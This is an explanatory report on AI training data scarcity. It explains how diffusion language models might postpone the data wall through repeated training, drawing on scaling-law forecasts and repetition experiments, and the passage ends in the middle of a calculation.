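# Would diffusion language models postpone the shortage of human text for training AI?

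## What is the data wall, and how does a diffusion language model learn from text?

Large language models learn to produce text by making predictions about text that people have written. The computation developers use to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. The supply of text grows much more slowly. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that the text on the indexed web, the part search engines cover, grows by between 0% and 10% a year. The data wall is the point at which the largest training sets equal the usable stock of public human text. That stock is the public text left after developers discard the low-quality part, plus an allowance for training on the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues projected that training sets would reach the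 wall between 2026 and 2032.

Most large language models are autoregressive: they learn to predict each piece of text from the text before it. A diffusion language model learns by restoring pieces of text that the training program has hidden at random. Experiments in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that diffusion models gain more from repeated training on the same text than autoregressive models do. A fixed stock of text would then support more useful training, and the data wall would arrive later. It is an open question whether the delay would be long enough to matter.

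### Tokens, epochs and loss

Language models read text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token corresponds to about 0.8 of a word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. One full pass over a training set is an epoch. If a training set holds U unique tokens, each counted once, and the model makes E passes over it, the total number of tokens that the model processes is

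D = U × E

The distinction between U and D matters because the web limits U, while the computation needed for training depends on D. Ni and colleagues, for example, trained a model on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. This took as much computation as one pass over 1.5 trillion fresh tokens would have. Developers of large models have typically trained for only one to four epochs, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

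Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.61. Researchers measure this loss in nats and often convert its average into perplexity by raising e to that power. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

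Loss on the training text is a poor guide to what a model has learned, since the model can lower it by memorizing. Researchers therefore hold some text out of training and measure the average loss on it, called the validation loss. When training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises, the model is overfitting, which means it is getting better at reproducing its training text but worse at predicting other text. Training repeatedly on the same text makes overfitting more likely, and the number of epochs a model can train for before it overfits is one measure of how much use it gets from that text. This measure is flawed, since Ni and colleagues observed that validation loss can rise without any fall in a model's benchmark scores, because a few very confident mistakes can push up the average loss.

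### Why more computation calls for more text

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Training takes about six of them for each parameter and each token, which gives the rule

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a larger model that reads less text or on a smaller model that reads more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the loss with a formula of this shape:

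L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. If a developer enlarges only the model, the third term soon accounts for most of the loss that can still be reduced, and adding parameters helps little. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that when model size doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. Training that best divides compute between model size and tokens is called compute-optimal, and in practice it means about 20 tokens per parameter. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that had used the same compute on about a quarter of the text.

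The figure of 20 has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the fit under three interpretations of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time. The figure is still a rule of thumb, and Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, note evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data.

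Putting the two rules together shows how compute drives the demand for text. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and the compute is 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3D². Solving for the text gives

D = √(20C / 6)

Text demand therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a training run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. A compute-optimal run of that size would use about 41 trillion tokens and a model with about 2 trillion parameters. When compute grows fivefold a year, demand for text grows about 2.2-fold. That is close to the roughly 2.4-fold annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues found in the training sets of notable language models. Even if the web grew 10% a year, it would take more than eight years to grow as much as demand grows in one year.

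Developers often train small models on more text than the compute-optimal rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run once they are in service. This practice, called overtraining, brings the data wall closer at any given level of compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters. Meta trained it on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens in total. By the 6ND rule, the run used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, only slightly more than Chinchilla's 6 × 10²³, but more than ten times as much text.

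The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues assumes that every token is new to the model. A developer who runs out of new tokens can still raise D by training for more epochs, but the model learns less from a token the second or tenth time than the first. How much less depends partly on what the model has to do with the text on each pass.

### One sentence, two training objectives

Take the sentence "The ferry left before the storm", and treat each of its six words as one token. An autoregressive model predicts the words from left to right, and its loss on a sentence of L tokens is

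Loss = − Σⱼ ln p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 1 to L

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, and the bar means "given". The model first predicts "The" with no earlier words, then "ferry" from "The", "left" from "The ferry", and so on up to "storm" from the five words before it. Suppose it gives the correct words probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/10, 1/20, 1/2 and 1/10. The six losses add up to 15.2, or 2.5 per word. The probabilities multiply to one in four million, which is the model's exact probability for the whole sentence.

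In the next epoch, the model gets the same six prediction tasks, with the same visible words and the same correct answers. By the fiftieth epoch, it can lower its training loss just by memorizing the answers.

Masked diffusion varies the exercise. The name diffusion comes from image generation, where a model learns to remove random noise from a picture step by step. Words have no natural equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, so, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, most open-source diffusion language models use hiding as their form of noise. For each training sequence the program draws a hiding rate r at random between 0 and 1. It then hides each token with probability r, independently of the others. The model receives what is left and predicts all the hidden tokens at once, using the visible tokens on both sides of each gap.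 The loss is

Loss = − average of [ (1/r) × Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ], summed over the hidden positions i

with the average taken over all hiding rates and all choices of hidden tokens. In practice the program makes one random draw each time the sentence comes up. Three epochs might go as follows, again with invented probabilities. An empty box marks a hidden word, and for simplicity the share of hidden words equals r exactly.

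| Hiding rate r | What the model receives | Probability given to each hidden word | Sum of −ln p | After weighting by 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | The □ left before □ □ | ferry 1/20, the 1/2, storm 1/20 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| 1/3 | The ferry □ before the □ | left 1/4, storm 1/10 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| 5/6 | □ □ □ □ □ storm | The 1/10, ferry 1/200, left 1/50, before 1/25, the 1/2 | 15.4 | 18.5 |

The weight 1/r corrects for the number of hidden words. At a rate of r the program hides 6r of the six words on average, and dividing by r brings the count back to six, so a draw with few gaps contributes as much to the loss as one with many. The random rate separates masked diffusion from BERT, an earlier kind of language model that learned to fill gaps at one fixed rate. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Arriola and colleagues, 2024) describes the diffusion objective as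 a mixture of such gap-filling losses. A model trained at every rate can also write new text, by starting from a fully hidden sequence and restoring a few tokens at a time until none are hidden.

Each epoch thus gives the model new prediction tasks on the same text. The model may have to predict any of the six words from any combination of the other five, which makes 6 × 32 = 192 distinct tasks, compared with six for the autoregressive model. The gap widens quickly with length. Ni and colleagues note that a sequence of L tokens has L prefixes but 2^L ways of hiding parts of it. For the 2,048-token sequences they used in training, 2^L has 617 digits, so no training run could cover every pattern. Many of these tasks are close to duplicates, however, and Ni and colleagues concede that not every pattern carries a distinct signal. The sentence also contains the same facts whichever words the program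 hides.

Because of this variety, a diffusion model learns more slowly than an autoregressive one for the same compute on text that it reads only once. Since r averages one half, the model is scored on only about half of the tokens in each pass, though the pass takes about as much computation as an autoregressive one. Some of the tasks are also nearly impossible, such as restoring five words from "storm" alone.

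### An exact loss and an upper bound

The two losses measure slightly different things. An autoregressive model predicts in one fixed order, so its loss is its exact error on a text. A masked diffusion model can restore the six words of the example one at a time in any of 720 orders, and the probability it gives the sentence is the average over all of them. Nobody can compute that average for a text of ordinary length. The training loss instead takes the logarithm of the probability for each order and then averages, which always gives a figure at least as high as the true error.

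If there are only two orders, and the model gives a sentence a probability of 1/100 in one and 1/10,000 in the other, the sentence's true probability under the model is the mean, about 1/200, and the true error is 5.3 nats. The diffusion loss instead averages the two separate errors, 4.6 and 9.2, which gives 6.9 nats. The reported diffusion loss is therefore an upper bound on the model's true error, and the size of the gap can't be determined from the bound alone.

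The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. When the reported loss is higher than an autoregressive model's, some or all of the difference may come from the looseness of the bound, so the two models may have the same true loss. The diffusion model's true advantage is at least as large as the reported difference when its reported loss is lower.

The gap between the bound and the exact value can be large. In *TUBE*, Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026) tested small models that write blocks of tokens from left to right and fill each block in random order. With blocks of four tokens, there are only 24 orders per block, few enough to compute the exact perplexity. The usual bound gave a perplexity of 21.4, while the exact figure was 18.5. A comparable autoregressive model scored 17.5, so the bound accounted for about three quarters of the apparent deficit. The rest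 was a real deficit, and the autoregressive model stayed ahead in every configuration they tested.

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) calculates a text's exact probability in a different way. Most large diffusion models restore tokens in an order set by a fixed rule, such as most confident prediction first, so only one order applies to any given text and its probability can be computed. Earlier work had used the bound to estimate that diffusion needs about 16 times as much compute as autoregression to reach the same loss. *DUEL* scored the same trained models exactly and lowered the estimate to about nine times.

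Comparing results from separate studies requires even more care, because researchers can only estimate the bound by sampling random maskings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of sampling method can change the absolute loss by up to a nat, but barely affects the best model size for a given budget. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether a reported figure is an exact likelihood or a bound, and whether both kinds of model used the same tokens and context length.

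### What has to be true for diffusion to postpone the wall

The argument that diffusion would postpone the data wall depends on several claims, and if any of them is false, the projected date does not change.

For rereading to postpone the shortage, a diffusion model must end up better than an autoregressive model after each has read the same limited text as many times as improves it. The gain must also be larger than easier remedies provide. A developer short of text can keep the autoregressive model and strengthen its weight decay, a training penalty that limits memorization by keeping the parameters small, or add synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten.

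The gain must then hold at web scale. Prabhudesai and colleagues worked with 25 to 100 million unique tokens, while Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds around 510 trillion tokens of raw text, about five million times as many as the largest dataset in that range. Developers must also be able to afford the compute, since by the 6ND rule training a model of a given size for a hundred epochs takes a hundred times as much compute as training it for one. Finally, the developers of the largest models would have to adopt diffusion before they reach the data wall, replacing a method they already know how to train and run.

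## How is the date of the data wall estimated, and how has the estimate held up?

The range of 2026 to 2032 comes from one forecast, which Villalobos and colleagues first published in 2022 and revised in 2024 with a new method and later dates. They estimated how much text developers could use, projected how much the largest training runs would need, and calculated when the two amounts would be equal.

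### The supply of usable text

Nobody has counted the pages on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred the number from search results. They chose 100 words, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of web text, and asked Google how many pages contain it. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, its index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was in fact 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives

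250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues used a range for each input instead of a single value and arrived at a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they multiplied the number of internet users by the amount each one writes. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms that search engines can't read, so that figure is an upper limit for the indexed part. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most open training sets come from, holds about 130 trillion.

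Much of this text is not worth training on. There is no accepted measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues relied on experiments in which researchers filtered web text and measured how well models learned from the rest. In one experiment, researchers used ordinary filters to cut Common Crawl data to a fifth of its size, and got the best results after discarding half of that. Adding the discarded half back worked no better than training repeatedly on the remaining tenth of the original data. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

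The last adjustment is for rereading. A study of repeated training had found that it can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its own size in fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of epochs and waste a great deal of compute. With a usable share of 20% and a repetition factor of 4, both near the middle of their ranges, the usable stock comes to

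510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

This matches the stock that Villalobos and colleagues expect when demand catches up. In a summary of the paper, they put the current stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

A change of training objective, such as a switch to diffusion, would affect this forecast mainly through the repetition factor, because the value of a tenth or fiftieth pass over the same text depends on how a model learns. The number of web pages and the share of them that is junk would stay the same. The cap of 5 reflects what developers were doing with autoregressive models when the forecast was made, and a method that gains more from repeated text would justify a higher cap. A new objective might also change the best number of tokens per parameter, which would change the demand for text.

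### The demand for text

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave the results equal weight. For the simpler projection, they fitted a trend to about 80 large language models from 2010 to 2024 and extended it. Training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year (95% interval roughly 1.9-fold to 3.0-fold). The largest sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so the trend gives 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026 and 138 trillion in 2027.

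Such growth can't continue indefinitely, because chips, electricity and money are limited. The other projection therefore starts with a forecast of the compute (C) available for the largest training run and converts it into an amount of text (D) with the compute-optimal rule, D = √(20C / 6). The result stays close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then grows more slowly.

### When the two meet

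Demand has to grow 40-fold to get from 10 trillion tokens to 400 trillion. At 2.4-fold a year, this takes

ln 40 / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

which leads from 2024 to early 2028. The full simulation, with a range for every input, also has its median in 2028. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens would use 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)², or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4.

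Because demand grows exponentially, even large errors in the supply estimate move the date by only a few years. Doubling the usable stock delays the wall by about nine and a half months, and multiplying it by ten delays it by 2.6 years. The table shows the same formula's results when one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Alternative | Change in the date |
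|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion | 1.6 years earlier |
| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 2,100 trillion | 1.6 years later |
| Usable share | 20% | 10% | 0.8 years earlier |
| Usable share | 20% | 40% | 0.8 years later |
| Annual growth of training sets | 2.4-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.9 years earlier |
| Annual growth of training sets | 2.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.5 years later |
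| Training tokens per parameter | 20 | 100 | 0.9 years earlier |

The last row covers overtraining. A developer who uses five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter needs about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would bring the wall forward to 2027, and that overtraining by a factor of 100 would have brought it forward to 2025. They considered a factor of 5 reasonable for the largest models. Overtraining gets more expensive as models grow, so Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of only about 10, compared with nearly 100 for the smallest version.

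The forecast leaves out text that is not public. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold roughly one quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and that messaging applications hold about as much. If developers could use all of it, the wall would arrive about a year and a half later. They doubted that this would happen, because training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and would probably face legal challenges. The text is also likely to be of lower quality than web pages, and competing companies control different parts of it.

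### What it would mean to run out

People who say that AI is running out of text may mean any of three events. The first is that developers have used every usable token once. Using the round numbers, the usable part of the indexed web is 510 trillion × 0.2, or about 100 trillion tokens, and the demand trend reaches that amount in 2.6 years, in the second half of 2026. The second is that developers have trained on the text so many times that further epochs are no longer worth the compute. The stock of 400 trillion tokens and the date of 2028 refer to this event. The third is that language models have stopped improving because they have nothing left to learn from.

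Villalobos and colleagues forecast when developers will use up the text, including the gains from training on it repeatedly, but they do not predict an end to progress. One reason is that developers can enlarge a model without adding text. The researchers used Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to calculate the possible gain with 300 trillion tokens. It was equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but required 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. This would sustain progress at a slowing rate for another three to six years, after which the models would stop improving.

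Recent models show the same effect on a smaller scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained two models in its V4 series on more than 32 trillion tokens each, one with 284 billion parameters and the other with 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model did significantly better on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek had expected because models with more parameters retain more of their training data. The larger model also used more compute, so the comparison doesn't show that adding parameters was the most compute-efficient way to improve.

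The other reason is that developers can look for more data elsewhere. Hiring people to write it would be slow. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They had more hope for synthetic text, training on other kinds of data, and methods that help models learn more from each token. They wrote that developers would put more resources into these techniques as text became scarce, and they expected the efforts to succeed.

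### How the forecast has changed

The first version of the forecast has already failed. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The authors later summarized the date for high-quality text as 2024, and the revision moved it to 2028.

The estimated date moved from 2024 to 2028 mostly because researchers changed their views on filtering and repetition, not because the web suddenly grew. Villalobos and colleagues explain that they had originally counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, which made the estimate five times larger. Evidence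 that models can be trained on the same text repeatedly without much harm multiplied it by another two to five. Together the two changes enlarged the stock by a factor of 10 to 25, which at 2.4-fold annual growth delays the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years. New findings about filtering or repetition could move the date again.

The next estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), was earlier: developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. The estimated stock was still between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, but training sets were now growing 2.7-fold a year. Elsewhere, the report says only that the stock might run out before 2030, especially if developers overtrain.

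Epoch AI nonetheless expected training to keep growing until 2030, with other data making up the shortfall. Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. Villalobos and colleagues gave a much lower estimate, putting all images and video at the equivalent of about 1,650 trillion text tokens, a little over three times the raw indexed web. They counted a second of video as 30 tokens of text. Both figures are uncertain because nobody knows how much a language model learns from a second of video compared with a sentence.

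An undated Epoch AI table of training sets, with entries up to August 2025, gives another growth rate for language models, 3.7-fold a year. If demand was 10 trillion tokens in 2024, it would reach 400 trillion in late 2026 at that rate, or in late 2027 at 2.7-fold growth. The choice of models and years for the trend line therefore moves the date by about a year.

### Training sets since 2024

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often publish the size of their training sets. The table below compares five of these models with Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced only as a preview. The figures in the first five rows are from Epoch AI. The token and parameter counts for V4-Pro are from DeepSeek, and its compute is calculated from them with the 6ND rule. The last column shows how much text each model would have trained on under the compute-optimal rule, given the compute it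 used.

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth preview (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 13 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 trillion |
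| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | more than 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 trillion |

The forecast trend was 24 trillion tokens for 2025 and 58 trillion for 2026. Qwen3 was well above the trend, while DeepSeek-V4 used a little more than half of the 2026 figure. DeepSeek's training sets roughly doubled between V3 and V4, growing about 1.7-fold a year. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's level, it reaches 400 trillion tokens in early 2028. Starting from DeepSeek-V4's level, it reaches that total in 2029, or around 2031 if it grows at DeepSeek's slower rate. One company's training sets can't show that demand has slowed everywhere, but they don't support a growth rate of 3.7-fold a year.

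The developers of all six models used more text than the compute-optimal rule prescribes, and Alibaba used nine times as much. This is partly because the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion. Its developers trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 650 per active parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues measured their ratio of 20 on models that use every parameter for every token, so the best ratio for mixtures of experts may well be different. A compute-based forecast that used 20 tokens per active parameter would have greatly underestimated how much text these developers used.

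Published dataset sizes are also not directly comparable with the estimated stock of text. Our World in Data (2026) explains that Epoch AI's measure of dataset size counts each data point once, however many times the model is trained on it, whereas the usable stock of 400 trillion tokens includes an allowance for rereading. A developer who made four passes over 30 trillion tokens would be listed at 30 trillion but would have used up nearly 120 trillion of the stock. A figure such as "more than 32 trillion tokens" on a model's information page also doesn't show how many of the tokens are repeats or were generated by a model. Even the makers of open models can withhold details about their text. NVIDIA, which also distributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists the model's data collection method as undisclosed.

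The data are also inconsistent. Epoch AI lists DBRX, a model from 2024, at 9 trillion, while Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens; some of the entries are probably in words rather than tokens. Epoch AI lists gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 trillion, which is four times as much as Qwen3 and more than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable text on the indexed web. The table includes no explanation for this figure, and it lists a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day at only 23 trillion. The larger figure may be a calculation from estimated compute, and it is too uncertain to count as evidence that a developer has reached the wall.

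### Compute at the frontier

The compute-based half of the forecast appears to have held up better. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and the usable stock of text would run out when a training run reaches 5 × 10²⁸, a hundred times as much. At fivefold annual growth this takes 2.9 years, which again gives 2028. Epoch AI expects compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 580 trillion tokens, well over the usable stock.

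Growth may not have stayed on this path. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, with a compute-optimal training set of about 90 trillion tokens. Either a developer has completed a run that large and outsiders have been unable to estimate its size, or growth has slowed. A slowdown would not be surprising, since Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew no faster than that, they would not reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP until 2030.

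Compute has also become a less reliable guide to the demand for text. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers post-train it to improve its reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. Post-training can use a lot of compute and very little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained the reasoning model R1 with tens of millions of tokens of human-generated data, from which the training process generated trillions. If half of Grok 4's compute had gone into post-training, the compute-optimal amount of text for its pretraining would fall from 41 trillion tokens to 29 trillion. Shifting compute to post-training in this way would postpone the data wall even if models got no better at learning from text.

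### Access to the text that exists

The forecast counts pages in Google's index, whether or not their owners allow AI developers to copy them. Some site owners now block the programs that collect pages for training. Blocking would bring the wall forward by about four months if it removed a quarter of the usable stock, and by about nine and a half months if it removed half. The true effect could be smaller, because developers may keep the pages they have already collected, or larger, if publishers of well-edited text are the most likely to block. Developers can pay for some of the text they lose. Fortune (2024) reported that technology companies were racing to secure high-quality sources, and sometimes paying for them.

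A global total also hides differences among languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI. That share of the indexed web would be about 7 trillion tokens, or perhaps 1.3 trillion after filtering. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than 25 times the filtered amount. The estimate is probably too low because Google's index and Common Crawl may underrepresent the non-Western web, as Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, developers who want a model to learn mainly from Chinese text would face a shortage years before the world's text ran out.

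### What developers say and what they withhold

Public statements from industry leaders differ. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt the growth of AI systems. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* quotes Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as later saying that developers had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in the previous year, leaving synthetic data as the only supplement. Musk gave no figures. His claim is hard to reconcile with a usable stock of several hundred trillion tokens, though it could be roughly true of the best text, or of text that developers have used once for training.

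Other accounts treat compute as the tighter limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slower growth of pretraining, which it describes as a pause, to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. It quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, as insisting that "pre-training isn't dead", and researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 had. If compute was what held pretraining back, a method that saves text by using more compute would have been of little use to AI companies at the time.

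Outsiders can't settle the matter because the developers of the most capable closed models do not publish the necessary figures. OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's training set, nor did Google for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues worked backward from estimated compute and got about 13 trillion tokens for each, while Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion. The two GPT-4 estimates differ by the equivalent of about a year of growth in demand.

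For later closed models, even the training compute is often a guess. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute-optimal training in that range would have required 13 trillion to 26 trillion tokens, and overtraining by a factor of 5 would raise the upper figure to 58 trillion. To compare such a model's data use with the usable stock, an outsider would need to know how many tokens of public human text its training used, how many times it repeated them, and how much of the remaining data was synthetic.

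## How much more do diffusion models gain from rereading the same text?

To compare diffusion and autoregressive models, researchers need to measure how much a model gains from each additional pass over the same text. They developed such a measure for autoregressive models, which are the baseline for the comparison.

### What repetition is worth to an autoregressive model

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 autoregressive models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. They used text from C4, a public collection of filtered web pages, and repeated it up to 1,500 times for some models. In one set of experiments, they held compute fixed and reduced the amount of unique text, so that a model with a quarter of the text made four passes, or epochs, over it. Up to about four epochs, the loss was almost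 the same as with fresh text, and the models did equally well on language tests. Returns then fell quickly. For a model with 4.2 billion parameters and 12 billion unique tokens, further repetition no longer helped by the fortieth epoch.

To put a number on this decline, Muennighoff and colleagues defined effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have taught a model as much as its repeated text did. They assumed that a token loses a fixed share of its value, δ, each time the model rereads it. The first pass is then worth 1, the second 1 − δ, the third (1 − δ)², and so on. Adding up E passes over U unique tokens gives, to a close approximation,

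D′ = U + U × R_D* × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R_D*))

where D′ is the effective data and R_D*, the repetition constant, equals (1 − δ)/δ. The researchers put D′ in place of D in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula and fitted R_D* to the losses they had measured. They got about 15.

A constant of 15 means that a token loses a sixteenth of its remaining value with each repetition. The tenth pass is worth 56% of the first, and the fiftieth is worth 4%. As E grows, D′ approaches U × (1 + R_D*), so no amount of rereading could make a dataset worth more than 16 times its size. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues allows for a factor of at most 5.

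R_D* is a decay constant, though researchers often call it a half-life. After R_D* repetitions, a token keeps 1/e of its value, or about 37%. The half-life is R_D* × ln 2, which is about ten repetitions when R_D* is 15.

The formula can't describe overfitting, because D′ never falls as E increases. But with 100 million unique tokens, the loss of several models rose at around 200 epochs before it fell again. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of the fit. They expected that developers could prevent the rise with suitable regularization (techniques that limit memorization) or by using a smaller model.

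Muennighoff and colleagues analyzed model size in the same way as repetition and found that surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. A developer short of text should therefore spend most of any extra compute on more epochs. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a lower loss (2.359) than one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs (2.376).

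### Diffusion on up to 100 million tokens

In a study presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and trained on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of C4 for up to 800 epochs. Both families used the same architecture and the same training settings, taken from Muennighoff and colleagues. The families differed only in which tokens the models could see and which they had to predict.

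The pattern was the same for all three amounts of text. Autoregressive models were ahead when compute was low, then stopped improving and began to overfit, while diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. These are the results for 100 million unique tokens:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one compute-optimal pass | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Epochs at the best loss | 50 | 500 |
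| Training compute of the best model (FLOP) | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The best losses correspond to perplexities of about 41 for the autoregressive model and 35 for the diffusion model. Diffusion was still improving at the highest epoch counts tested, so 3.55 may not be the lowest loss it could reach. Its reported loss is also an upper bound, so its true advantage is at least 0.16 nats. Training the best diffusion model took about 29 times as much compute as training the best autoregressive one. By the 6ND rule, the diffusion model had roughly 410 million parameters and the autoregressive model 140 million.

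Prabhudesai and colleagues also point out that repetition cut the diffusion loss by 67% and the autoregressive loss by only 48%. This comparison overstates diffusion's advantage. Their tokenizer has about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a loss of 10.8. The diffusion model's loss was still close to that after one pass, which means it had learned almost nothing, and most of its 67% improvement was catching up with the autoregressive model.

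A better way to judge the gap of 0.16 nats is to ask how much extra text would have closed it. Muennighoff and colleagues used the same corpus and tokenizer, and their best autoregressive loss on 100 million tokens was 3.72, nearly identical to the 3.71 here. With 400 million tokens, their best loss was 3.26. Fourfold more text therefore lowered the loss by 0.46 nats. If the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text, an improvement of 0.16 takes

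4^(0.16/0.46) ≈ 1.6

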